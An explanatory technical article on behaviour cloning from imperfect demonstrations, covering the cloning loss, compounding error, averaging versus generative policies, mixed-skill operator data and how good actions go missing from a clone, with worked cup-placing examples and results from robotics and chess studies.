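# Imitation learning from imperfect demonstrations: inherited variation, missing actions and fine-tuning with reward

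## What behaviour cloning learns from and how its result is scored

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system to do a task from recordings of a person or another system doing it. Behaviour cloning, the simplest of these methods, treats imitation as an ordinary prediction problem. The system learns to predict what the demonstrator did at each moment from what the demonstrator observed. Researchers applied behaviour cloning to self-driving vehicles as early as 1988, and it is now used in much of robot manipulation and in one stage of training language models.

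Demonstrations are useful where good behaviour is easy to show but hard to score with a formula. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give robotic grasping as an example. But a system trained to imitate demonstrations, called a *clone*, picks up the demonstrator's habits. People are inconsistent from one attempt to the next, and a clone tends to reproduce that inconsistency. It also seldom tries a method that nobody used in the recordings, even if that method is the best one.

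### States, actions and rewards

A robot arm might have to pick up a cup and set it down on a marked spot. The *state* is then the full physical situation, including the arm's position and the cup's weight and slipperiness. The robot has only an *observation* of that state, here a camera image and the readings of its joint sensors. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out that an image can reveal an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain. An *action* is one command to the arm. A common format uses seven numbers, three to shift the gripper, three to rotate it and one to open or close it. Most current robot systems predict an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions, from a single observation and execute all or part of the chunk before taking in a new observation.

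A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation, written π(a | o) for action a and observation o. The actions with more than zero probability form its *support*. Running a policy for one whole attempt produces a *trajectory*, an alternating list of observations and actions. The *demonstrator* counts as a policy too, whether it is one person, a program or a dozen operators with different styles. The theory doesn't require it to be good. Foster and colleagues treat their expert as an arbitrary policy, and Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, allow theirs to be both random and suboptimal.

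A *reward* is a number that scores an action, a chunk or a whole attempt. The simplest one for the cup is 1 if it ends up standing on the mark and 0 otherwise. The *expected reward* of a policy is the average total over the trajectories that the policy itself produces:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\right]$$

where H is the number of steps in an attempt. With a success-or-failure reward that ends the attempt, J is simply the probability of success.

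This example, with invented figures, shows how these quantities interact in a single decision. The gripper is holding the cup near the mark, and five chunks are available. The reward runs from 0 to 1 according to how quickly and cleanly the cup comes to rest.

| Action | What the arm does | Reward | Demonstrator's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lowers the cup in one smooth motion | 0.9 | 10% |
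| B | Lowers it with a pause halfway | 0.7 | 60% |
| C | Sets it down off the mark, then nudges it across | 0.3 | 30% |
| D | Swings and lowers at once, along a shorter arc | 1.0 | 0% |
| E | Lets go too early | 0.0 | 0% |

The demonstrator's expected reward is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.60. This is below the 1.0 available from D, partly because the demonstrator varies among A, B and C and partly because it never uses D. *Reinforcement Learning for Flow-Matching Policies* (Pfrommer, Huang and Sojoudi, 2025) formalises this distinction.

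### The cloning loss

Behaviour cloning adjusts the parameters θ of a policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Equivalently, it minimises the negative log-likelihood over the dataset 𝒟:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\right]$$

A demonstrated action adds nothing to the loss if the policy gave it probability 1, and its contribution grows large as that probability approaches zero.

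With unlimited data, the average over the dataset becomes an average over everything the demonstrator does. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, state what the loss then measures, and the derivation takes two lines. Write π_D for the demonstrator, and add and subtract log π_D:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_D(a \mid o)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid o)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_D(a \mid o)\right]$$

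$$= \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_D(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\big)\right] + \text{constant}$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero only when the two are the same. The constant is the demonstrator's own randomness, which does not depend on θ. So if the model is flexible enough, the best possible clone copies the demonstrator exactly in the situations the demonstrator visits.

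For problems small enough to write out as a table, Wagenmaker and colleagues minimise the loss by setting the clone's probability for each action in a situation to the fraction of recorded visits to that situation on which the demonstrator took it. Ten recordings of the cup decision with one A, six Bs and three Cs would give 10%, 60% and 30%, the same percentages as in the table. In a situation that the recordings never reach, the loss does not constrain the clone, so they make every action equally likely.

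Behaviour cloning does not use reward, so swapping the rewards of A and C would not change training. An exact copy of the demonstrator has a loss of 0.90 (with natural logarithms) and earns a reward of 0.60. A policy that picked A 98% of the time, and B and C 1% each, would earn 0.89, but its loss would be 4.15. Training on the cloning loss would pull this better policy back towards the demonstrator.

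Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, reach the same conclusion starting from policy-gradient methods, a standard way of training with reward. These methods multiply each action's log-probability by an estimate of how much better than average the action was. If that multiplier is fixed at 1 for every demonstrated action, the result is the cloning loss, so cloning in effect gives every recorded action equal credit.

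### Three kinds of policy

The loss defines what the policy should match, and the policy's form limits how closely it can. The oldest form for continuous actions is squared-error regression. The network outputs one action or chunk, and training minimises its squared distance from the recorded one. This is equivalent to the cloning loss if actions are assumed to scatter around the prediction in a bell curve of fixed width. The best prediction is then the mean of the demonstrated actions. If demonstrators grasp the cup by its handle in half the recordings and by its rim in the other half, the mean may be a grasp at neither. Replacing squared error with absolute error changes the target to the median of each number separately. Gao and colleagues observe that these medians can also combine into an invalid chunk.

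Diffusion and flow matching avoid the averaging by turning random noise into an action chunk step by step. Flow matching is the easier of the two to write down. Each training example takes a recorded chunk a, a random noise vector z of the same size and a random time t between 0 and 1. It then forms a point on the straight line between noise and chunk, and trains a network v to predict the direction of travel:

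$$x_t = (1-t)\,z + t\,a, \qquad \text{loss} = \left\| v_\theta(x_t, o, t) - (a - z) \right\|^2$$

To act, the policy draws fresh noise and moves it along the predicted direction in K small steps, adding v/K each time. At the start, the point is pure noise and gives no information about where it will end, so the best prediction points towards the average chunk. Further along, the point lies nearer to one grasp than the other, and the predicted direction bends towards the nearer one. Different draws of noise therefore end at different grasps. With ideal training, the chunks follow the demonstrator's distribution, which is also the target of the cloning loss. Computing the probability of a particular chunk takes much more computation than sampling one, because it requires running the path backwards and adding up correction terms.

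A diffusion policy learns to reverse a process that gradually corrupts a chunk with noise. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, present flow matching as a distinct mathematical approach. Gao and colleagues see less of a difference, because under the usual Gaussian noise the direction that flow matching predicts can be converted directly into a prediction of the noise or of the clean chunk. Nahim and colleagues emphasise the practical difference in speed, since flow matching can often generate a sample with one to five network evaluations, while diffusion often needs tens or hundreds.

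For a language model, the observation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or fragment of a word. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Supervised fine-tuning on example responses minimises the negative log-likelihood of each token, so it is behaviour cloning. Token prediction also works for robots. RT-2 and OpenVLA, two models that map images and instructions to robot commands, divide the range of each of the seven command numbers into bins and predict the bins as tokens.

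For robots, the choice between these forms matters less than the handle-or-rim example suggests. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) trained regression and flow policies with the same network architectures on 28 benchmarks. Flow beat regression by more than 5% on only a handful, mostly tasks that demand high precision. They also replaced a flow policy's sampled chunk with the mean of 64 samples. On Tool-Hang, a simulated task of assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it, this lowered success only from 80% to 76%. Averaging would probably have done more harm if the samples fell into incompatible groups. Their explanation is that camera images and joint readings vary so much that a dataset rarely contains two conflicting actions for nearly the same observation. The cup table is simpler than real robot data because one situation recurs exactly.

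### Compounding error

The table also leaves out what happens over many decisions in a row. The KL divergence in the cloning loss covers only situations that the demonstrator visited. Suppose the clone closes the gripper a few millimetres to the left of where the demonstrator would have. The cup now hangs at a slight tilt, which no recording shows, so the clone's next prediction is less reliable and the tilt grows. Through this *compounding error*, a policy that is nearly right at every recorded step can still drift into situations where it has learned nothing useful.

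How fast errors reduce reward over an attempt depends on the kind of action. Under the classic bound, which *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) applies to web-browsing language models, an error rate of ε per step can reduce the total reward by on the order of εH² over H steps, because the policy can err at each step and each mistake can spoil up to H remaining steps. Foster and colleagues showed that this bound is often too pessimistic. If the total reward of an attempt stays within a fixed range and the policy uses the same parameters at every step, cloning with the log-likelihood loss can need no more demonstrations for long tasks than for short ones. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap to the expert stayed flat or shrank slightly as attempts grew longer.

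Cloning is harder when actions are continuous. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the physical system damps out disturbances on its own. Their result applies when the clone is also smooth and deterministic, or adds only noise that does not depend on the state. The more favourable theory assumes that a clone can pick exactly the expert's action most of the time. This is feasible when the clone chooses from a list of tokens, but not when it predicts a continuous value such as a gripper position, because the prediction is always slightly off.

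Executing actions in chunks reduces the growth of error. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) analysed the worst case for smooth systems. They found that over H steps, error can grow as 2^H when a policy chooses one action at a time, but at most as (k + 1)^(H/k) when it executes chunks of k actions. For 20 steps and chunks of five, those factors are about a million and 1,296. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, chunking raised average success from 68.9% to 89.2%.

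In their experiments, a policy that chose a fresh action at every step, from an observation several steps old, reached 94.0%. This is evidence against the usual explanation that chunking helps because the policy makes fewer decisions. An older observation comes from before some of the drift, so it looks more like the recordings. Delay accounted for only part of the gain on Tool-Hang, where single-step policies succeeded 28.0% of the time, delayed ones 51.6% and chunked ones 75.2%. The researchers attribute the remaining gain to an effect like that of averaging several models, since a chunked policy learns to predict each action from many different delays.

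Because of compounding error, the cloning loss on held-out demonstrations is a poor guide to a clone's performance. Pan and colleagues found that regression and flow policies had the same held-out prediction error, but regression succeeded in 58% of attempts on Tool-Hang and flow in 78%, averaged over three architectures. Measuring expected reward requires running the clone on the task.

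## What a clone does with demonstrations that vary

Two recordings of the same task are never identical. A new operator may fumble the cup and try again where an experienced one succeeds on the first try. Even a careful operator's hand wobbles, so repetitions differ by a few millimetres. Some differences are choices between equally good strategies, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. Operators also pause for varying lengths of time, for instance while lining up an insertion.

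Other differences have a cause that the observation leaves out. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, point out that people controlling a robot remotely may respond to earlier events in the attempt, or to the control device, as well as to the current view. Suppose an operator always waits ten steps before lowering the cup, and the camera image stays the same during the wait. A policy that receives only the current image cannot count the steps, so it cannot distinguish this regular wait from a random one. If it copied the operator's action frequencies exactly, it would start moving with probability 1/11 at each step. Its waits would still average ten steps, but about one in fifty would last forty or more.

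### Why an exact copy scores the average

Suppose the demonstrator in the cup example is really three operators who recorded equally many attempts:

| Policy | A (reward 0.9) | B (reward 0.7) | C (reward 0.3) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator 1 | 30% | 70% | 0% | 0.76 |
| Operator 2 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.62 |
| Operator 3 | 0% | 30% | 70% | 0.42 |
| Exact clone of all three | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.60 |

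Expected reward is a weighted sum of the action probabilities, so averaging the operators' probabilities also averages their expected rewards. The clone gets 0.60, better than operator 3 but worse than the other two. More generally, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that if all demonstrators face the same mix of situations, a clone that matches their combined distribution never scores above the best of them. The same argument applies to a whole attempt if the clone matches the distribution of complete trajectories.

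Cloning weights every recorded action equally, so a clone can learn to make mistakes even when its network has the information needed to avoid them.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studies Maia-2, a chess model that predicts the move a human of a given rating would play. The researchers collected more than a million positions where the model blunders at the lowest rating setting and finds the best move at higher ones. Set below 1200, it chose the best move in only 14.4% of these positions. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read 172 features of the board, such as threats to particular pieces, from the model's internal activations. The classifiers averaged about 96% accuracy, which hardly changed with the rating setting. When the researchers retrained only the final layer to output best moves, using a separate copy for each feature, the score below 1200 rose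 to 82.8%. Maia-2 was trained to predict the human move, so correctly predicting a human's blunder counted as a right answer.

Many tasks also don't require an exact copy. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) emphasises that a learner can match a demonstrator's reward without matching the distribution of its actions. A policy that always chose B would disagree with the cup operators on 40% of decisions but would earn a reward of 0.70.

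### Clones that outscore their demonstrators

The clone of the three operators can be made to always choose B without further training. Language models usually have a *temperature* setting, τ, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1 the model samples from the distribution it learned, and as τ approaches zero it always picks the most probable action. For the cup, τ = 0.5 gives A 2%, B 78% and C 20%, with an expected reward of 0.63. As τ approaches zero, the expected reward rises to 0.70, which beats the average operator but not operator 1.

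Zhang, Zhu and colleagues showed in chess that a clone can beat even its best demonstrator when its moves are sampled at low temperature. They trained language-model-style networks on the text of public games, keeping only games between players below a maximum rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. They describe low temperature as a majority vote. Weak players often find reasonable moves and blunder in different places, so the sensible move tends to get the most votes. For the model trained on players up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, with much larger gains in a few positions.

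The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Its training games had less varied moves, and the researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. A vote removes the errors that players make independently but not the errors that most of them share.

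The follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), tested this with invented facts. The researchers generated text from simulated experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and had a wrong answer for the rest, then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on the mixture. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer, but only about 20% when it sampled answers at a temperature of 1. About 20 experts gave the right answer to any one question, while the other 80 were spread over many wrong answers, so the right answer was usually the most common. If 30 experts had shared the same wrong answer, that answer would have been the most common instead.

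Abreu and colleagues also describe an exception to the rule that an exact copy cannot outperform the best expert it learned from. If experts contribute more examples on the subjects they know best, the combined data are weighted toward the best expert in each situation. A clone sampling at temperature 1 can then outscore every individual expert. Robot data would have this property if each operator mostly recorded the parts of a task they did well.

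The vote has no access to reward, so it can also make a policy worse. If the cup operators had chosen C 60% of the time and B 30%, an exact copy would earn 0.48, while a policy that always took the most common action would earn 0.30.

### What squared error does with the same data

Squared-error regression predicts the mean, which is a good target when recordings differ only by noise. If an operator's hand wobbles by 6 mm around the intended position, the mean of four recordings is typically off by about 3 mm, and the mean of 36 by about 1 mm.

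Belkhale and colleagues saw this dependence on the amount of data when they added random noise to scripted controllers in two simulated tasks, steering a point around an obstacle and fitting a square nut onto a peg. With 1,000 recordings of the first task and 200 of the second, the clones tolerated moderate noise. Some improved, because the noise took the controller through a wider range of states. With 10 and 50 recordings respectively, the noise did much more damage, since a few noisy examples were not enough to recover the underlying action.

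Averaging fails when the recordings contain incompatible strategies. Suppose half the demonstrators pass 10 cm to the left of an obstacle and half pass 10 cm to the right. Predicting the middle path gives a squared error of 100 cm² on every recording. Predicting the right-hand path gives zero on half of them and 400 cm² on the others, an average of 200 cm². The middle path has the lower loss even though it hits the obstacle, and collecting more data does not change that.

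*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this failure in four navigation tasks with between 2 and 16 valid routes. Each policy had to plan all 60 steps from a single starting image. Regression followed an invalid average path and never succeeded on any task. Policies that could represent several routes did better, but on the two 16-route tasks they succeeded only 37% to 52% of the time, even though they covered nearly every route.

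Such conflicts may arise at only a few moments in a task. *MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation task in which demonstrators take different routes at a junction but all pass through a narrow gate in the same way. Its policy starts from a mixture of random noise and the robot's recent actions, and learns to use more noise where the demonstrators' next actions diverge. On four real-robot tasks, the policy had a higher average success rate than ordinary flow matching and took 83% less time to compute an action.

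### Mixing operators of different skill

The 2021 robomimic study by Mandlekar and colleagues measured how training on several operators' demonstrations affects a clone. One experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each task, and six operators of varying skill recorded 50 each, for a total of 300. The researchers compared plain cloning with a recurrent policy, which carries information forward from earlier observations. On Square, the simulated nut-and-peg task, plain cloning succeeded 78.7% of the time with the single expert's data and 52.7% with the larger mixed set. The recurrent policy's success rate fell from 84.0% to 78.0%.

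The six operators formed three pairs, which the study labels "better", "okay" and "worse". The table gives success rates for each pair's 100 demonstrations and for combinations of two pairs. In the Can task, the robot moves a drink can from one bin to another.

| Training data | Can, plain | Can, recurrent | Square, plain | Square, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
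| Okay | 72.0% | 95.3% | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Worse | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Better + worse | 76.0% | 100.0% | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Okay + worse | 74.7% | 98.7% | 28.7% | 55.3% |
| Better + okay | 90.7% | 100.0% | 56.7% | 74.0% |

Adding the worse operators' data to the better operators' data lowered plain cloning's score by 12 points on Square and 7 on Can. Adding it to the okay operators' data made little difference. So the harm depended on how much the operators differed, as it would for a policy that averages its sources. The recurrent policy improved with every addition. Mandlekar and colleagues attribute this to its use of history, which could help it recognise a pause or follow one operator's style within an attempt. The comparison does not isolate these causes, because memory may also have reduced compounding error.

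The cloning loss ignores reward. One way to address this is *offline reinforcement learning*, which trains on the same recordings with reward included. The study tried two of these algorithms, BCQ and CQL, which estimate how much future reward each action leads to. The reward depended only on whether the task succeeded. On data from partly trained simulated robots, BCQ beat plain cloning by 91.3% to 65.3% on a lifting task and by 75.3% to 64.7% on Can. On human data, BCQ did much worse than cloning. For Square, it reached 50.0% with the single expert's data and 14.0% with the six operators' data, while CQL reached 5.3% and 0.7%.

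BCQ and CQL also did poorly on a simpler test. For each of 100 starting positions in the Can task, one operator recorded a success and a deliberate failure in which the can landed outside the bin. Plain cloning succeeded 64.0% of the time, BCQ 44.7% and CQL 6.0%. IRIS, which combines reward estimates with memory, did best at 75.3%.

Plain cloning scored 64.0%, although a perfect copy of those paired recordings would succeed only half the time. The scoring method is a simpler explanation for the difference than cloning having filtered out some failures. The study tested 40 versions of each policy during training, with 50 attempts each, and reported the highest score. If all 40 had a true success rate of 50%, the highest score would still average about 65%.

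### Action divergence

Belkhale and colleagues provide a way to reason about why inconsistent data make a clone drift. They define *action divergence* as the distance between the clone's action distribution and the demonstrator's in a given state. Writing π_θ for the clone, π_D for the demonstrator and ρ for the distribution of states that each visits over H steps, they prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\theta \,\|\, \rho_D) \;\le\; \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-t)\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\theta^t}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_D(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

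The clone and the demonstrator act in the same physical world, so their states can differ only because their earlier actions did. The gap between their states at any step is therefore at most the sum of the action divergences before it. Averaging over the attempt counts each divergence once for every step it can affect, so the divergence at step t has weight H − t. In a 100-step attempt, a divergence of 0.1 at each of the first ten steps adds 0.955 to the bound, while the same divergence at each of the last ten adds 0.055.

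The bound, unlike the cloning loss, depends on the states that the clone itself visits. Inconsistent demonstrators make the divergence harder to reduce, even for a very flexible policy, because each state appears only a few times in the data. That is enough to identify a habit that never varies, but not to estimate a widely spread distribution well.

Inconsistency is also hard to measure. Belkhale and colleagues estimated action variance in the robomimic data by grouping similar states. On the Square task, the okay operators had a higher variance than the better ones (0.099 against 0.062). In these runs, their clones also succeeded less often (12% against 36%). But the worse operators had the lowest variance, 0.061, and their clones succeeded only 2% of the time. The researchers noticed that these operators grasped the nut in different places, and suspect that a single-step measure misses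 choices whose effects appear later. The average length of an attempt matched the ranking of the operators better, at 190 steps for the better pair, 250 for the okay pair and 350 for the worse pair.

### Do generative policies win by keeping several strategies?

A common explanation for the success of diffusion and flow policies is that they preserve strategies that regression would average away. The robomimic study gave this idea some support. Replacing a policy that outputs a mixture of bell curves with a deterministic one cut success substantially on the six-operator data, with a relative drop of 58% on the two-arm Transport task.

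Two results from Pan and colleagues count against the explanation. In their comparison on 28 benchmarks, flow clearly beat regression on only a handful of tasks. Averaging 64 sampled chunks, which would have blended any incompatible strategies, also did little harm on Tool-Hang. On Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, the score was 97% with random starting noise and 95% with the mean of the samples. On Kitchen, which consists of several household subtasks, the scores were 99% and 97%. Starting from zero noise, a rough counterpart to a low temperature, gave the same scores as random noise, with no improvement like the one in chess.

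Regression policies also used more than one strategy. Across 1,000 attempts at Kitchen, they completed the subtasks in about as many different orders as flow policies did. A deterministic policy produces one action for each observation, but slightly different observations can lead to different sequences of actions.

Pan and colleagues also retrained both kinds of policy on data without random variation, which they collected by running a flow policy from zero noise. On Tool-Hang, the flow policy still did better, 72% to 64%. They conclude, correctly, that hidden variation cannot fully explain flow's advantage. But the gap was 20 points with the original human data, so variation may explain a good part of it on this task. The exact share is uncertain because the new data also came from a different demonstrator.

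The researchers built a two-step policy to find the source of flow's remaining advantage over regression. It predicts a chunk of actions, scales it by 0.9 and feeds it back into the network for a second prediction. Training adds noise to the second step's input and uses squared error for both steps, so the policy never learns a distribution. On LIBERO-10, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, it reached 82.2%, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression. Across the harder benchmarks, versions with only the noise or only the second step did no better than regression. The researchers found that flow and the two-step policy stay closer to plausible actions than regression does after the robot has drifted, but don't know why.

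Datres and colleagues help reconcile these results with the failures of averaging. They estimated how many distinct strategies demonstrators used in similar situations. The estimates averaged between 1.0 and 1.23 on five standard simulated benchmarks, including Push-T and Kitchen, so regression had few differing strategies to average. They then recorded a surgical robot grasping tissue in two different ways. The estimate was 2.27 for chunks of 30 actions, and regression never succeeded. Yet one generative policy that had collapsed to a single grasp still succeeded 85% of the time, because the robot needed only one valid strategy and either would do.

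### How generative policies lose strategies

That collapse was not an isolated case. In a flow or diffusion policy, nearby noise values normally produce nearby actions. To keep two distant strategies, the policy must switch sharply from one to the other as the noise changes, or else some noise values will produce actions in between. Datres and colleagues proved that the number of strategies with more than a chosen probability is at most

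$$1 + c\,\frac{L}{\Delta}$$

where L is the greatest rate at which the action can change with the noise, Δ is the distance between strategies, and c depends only on the chosen probability. Training methods that keep a network smooth limit L and can therefore remove strategies. In the navigation tasks, two flow policies with sharp transitions succeeded 99% and 100% of the time. On the two 16-route tasks the transitions were gentler, about half of the interpolated noise values led to invalid paths between routes, and success was 47% and 41%.

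Some policies, including ACT, a widely used policy that predicts action chunks, use a hidden code to represent the choice of strategy. ACT's training penalizes the information in this code with strength β. Distinguishing K equally common strategies takes ln K units of information, and Datres and colleagues showed that the penalty limits the code to C/β units, where C is a constant. They conclude that ACT's default of β = 10 is likely to leave only one strategy per situation.

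Ordinary diffusion policies can lose strategies even when the data are perfectly balanced. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, started Push-T with the block turned 180° from its target, so that clockwise and anticlockwise pushes were equally good. Every training batch paired each demonstration with its mirror image. Across ten training runs, the policies pushed in their more common direction in 97.6% of attempts on average, and eight of the ten policies never pushed the other way in 50 attempts. The more common direction varied from run to run. On two tasks with four strategies, one strategy never appeared in the attempts.

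Diffusion itself did not force this outcome. When the researchers calculated the ideal denoising steps directly from the demonstrations, the resulting chunks used both directions about equally. They trace the problem to training that pairs each chunk with random noise. Where noise blurs the two strategies together, the best prediction is their average, and the network must learn to separate them as the noise decreases. At the critical noise level, a change along the line between the strategies shifted the network's predictions only 5.6% as much as it shifted the ideal ones.

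Zhang, Chen and colleagues reduced the collapse by matching each chunk in a batch to nearby noise. This raised the rarer Push-T direction from 2.4% to 35% of attempts without reducing the task score. But when rotating a QR code, the method recovered a missing strategy that worked only 40% of the time, and overall success fell from 86.7% to 73.3%. On two real humanoid tasks, using both arms equally coincided with drops in success from 75% to 60% and from 100% to 90%, though each comparison used a single training run.

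### When a clone copies, narrows or averages

A clone is most likely to reproduce the variation among demonstrators when it predicts tokens, samples at a temperature of 1 and has many recordings of each situation. Robot datasets seldom have that many recordings, so most robot clones learn roughly one action per observation, whichever form of policy they use. A clone trained with squared error averages the demonstrated actions, which is harmful when incompatible strategies follow nearly identical observations. The risk is greater when the clone predicts long chunks of actions, because the strategies have more time to diverge before the robot's next observation. In the tissue-grasping data, the estimated number of strategies rose from 1.47 for chunks of 10 actions to 2.27 for chunks of 30.

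Narrowing to one strategy avoids the invalid average, but cloning doesn't ensure that the remaining strategy is the best one. Low temperature keeps the most common action, and the collapsed diffusion policies kept a direction that depended on the training run. Either direction solved Push-T, so losing variety did no harm there. In the cup example, a similar collapse could make the clone nudge the cup across the table every time.

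## How actions go missing from a clone

The diffusion policies that pushed the block in only one direction had seen recordings of both, so training dropped a strategy that the data contained. An action can also be absent from a clone because the recordings happen to miss it, or because the demonstrator never takes it. With ten recordings of the cup decision, the three cases could look like this:

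| Why the action is absent | Action | Demonstrator's probability | Recordings that contain it | Clone's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator never takes it | D | 0% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| The recordings happen to miss it | A | 10% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| Training drops it | A | 10% | 1 of 10 | Close to 0% |

An operator may never use D, the shorter motion that swings and lowers the cup at once, because it takes more skill than they have or seems too risky with a full cup. An operator watching through a delayed video link may keep every movement slow, and some control devices can't rotate and lower the gripper at the same time. Recording more demonstrations under the same conditions would not add D. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, treats this limit on the clone's performance as part of the design, since an imitator is not generally meant to outperform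 its expert.

More recordings help if A is missing from the existing ones by chance. If the recordings contain A but training dropped it, the training has to change.

An action is missing when the recordings cover a situation but the clone has learned to do something else there every time. A missing state is a situation that no recording shows, like the tilted cup in the example of compounding error. A clone that matches recorded frequencies chooses at random in that state, so it would try even D 20% of the time.

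### The chance of missing a good action

The demonstrator takes A 10% of the time. If the recordings are independent, the chance that ten of them all miss A is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With twenty recordings the chance is 12%, and it takes 29 to bring it below 5%. If the recordings do miss A, a clone that matches their frequencies gives A zero probability. The best remaining action is B, so fine-tuning that only shifts probability among the actions the clone already takes can't raise its reward above 0.7, although the demonstrator sometimes earns 0.9. In a task with 20 such decisions, each recorded ten times, the clone would lack the best action at about seven of them.

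Independence is an optimistic assumption. In the earlier example with three operators, only operator 1 used A, so if operators 2 and 3 make all the recordings, A will never appear in them.

Losing an action barely changes the clone's average reward. When ten recordings miss A, they contain B and C in a ratio of two to one on average, and the clone earns about 0.57 instead of the demonstrator's 0.60. Other sets of ten recordings contain A more often than the demonstrator chooses it, and their clones earn more than 0.60. Averaged over all possible datasets, the clone earns exactly 0.60, because the recorded frequencies match the demonstrator's on average.

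### Action coverage

Wagenmaker and colleagues introduced a measure that does register the loss. A policy π has *action coverage* γ, for some γ above zero, if

$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\ge\; \gamma \cdot \pi_D(a \mid s) \qquad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

In tasks with a fixed number of steps, the condition must hold at every step. Because probabilities add up to one, γ is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the clone copies the demonstrator's probabilities exactly. If 20 recordings contain one A, thirteen Bs and six Cs, the clone takes A 5% of the time, while the demonstrator takes it 10% of the time, so the largest possible γ is 0.5. If the recordings contain no A, no positive γ satisfies the condition.

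The number of attempts needed grows as 1/γ. With γ = 0.5, the clone may need twice as many attempts as the demonstrator to produce a particular action. For A, that means 20 attempts on average instead of 10. This affects best-of-N, which can only choose among the actions it draws, and any fine-tuning method that learns from the clone's own attempts.

Action coverage compares the clone with the demonstrator, not with the best possible policy. D has probability zero under the demonstrator, so a clone can have perfect action coverage without ever trying it. The measure therefore detects actions that the recordings missed or that training dropped, but not actions the demonstrator never takes.

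### How a clone can match its demonstrator and still lack coverage

The usual theory of imitation measures something else, the clone's shortfall in expected reward. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, analysed a clone that matches recorded frequencies in a task with S states and H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Given T recorded attempts, they proved that

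$$J(\pi_D) - \mathbb{E}\left[J(\pi_{\text{clone}})\right] \;\lesssim\; \frac{H^2 S \log T}{T}$$

The expectation is over possible datasets, and the symbol ≲ hides a constant factor. The bound holds however inconsistent the demonstrator is, and it does not depend on the number of available actions. As in the cup example, this is because the clone's frequencies are correct on average in states that the recordings cover. Rajaraman and colleagues showed that the expected shortfall comes only from attempts in which the clone enters a state that no recording contains.

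A rough calculation gives most of the formula. Suppose the demonstrator reaches a certain state at a certain step with probability p. The state is absent from all T recordings at that step with probability (1 − p)ᵀ, so the chance that it is both unrecorded and reached in a new attempt is p(1 − p)ᵀ. This is at most 0.37/T for any p. Summing over S states and H steps gives at most 0.37SH/T, and each such event can reduce the reward by up to H. The extra factor of log T enters the proof when the demonstrator varies its actions.

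The bound grows faster with H than Foster and colleagues' result, under which long tasks need no more demonstrations than short ones. Here the total reward can grow with the number of steps, and the policy must learn each step separately.

No method that lacks reward can do much better on every task. Rajaraman and colleagues constructed tasks on which any learner falls short by at least the order of H²S/T. In an unrecorded state, the learner knows neither what the demonstrator would do nor where each action leads, so it has to guess, and its errors compound. The limit holds even if the learner can make T attempts of its own and ask the demonstrator what to do during them. Rajaraman and colleagues reduced the shortfall to the order of H^(3/2)S/T for a learner that knows exactly how the environment responds to each action and has a demonstrator that never varies.

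A clone can be nearly optimal by this standard and still be impossible to improve from its own attempts. Wagenmaker and colleagues proved this with a single choice among three actions. The demonstrator takes the first action with probability 1 − 4ε and each of the other two with probability 2ε, where ε is at most 1/8. One of those two earns a reward of 1, and the remaining actions earn 0. The recordings don't include rewards, so they don't show which of the two earns 1. With ε = 0.01, the demonstrator takes the first action 96% of the time and earns 0.02 on average.

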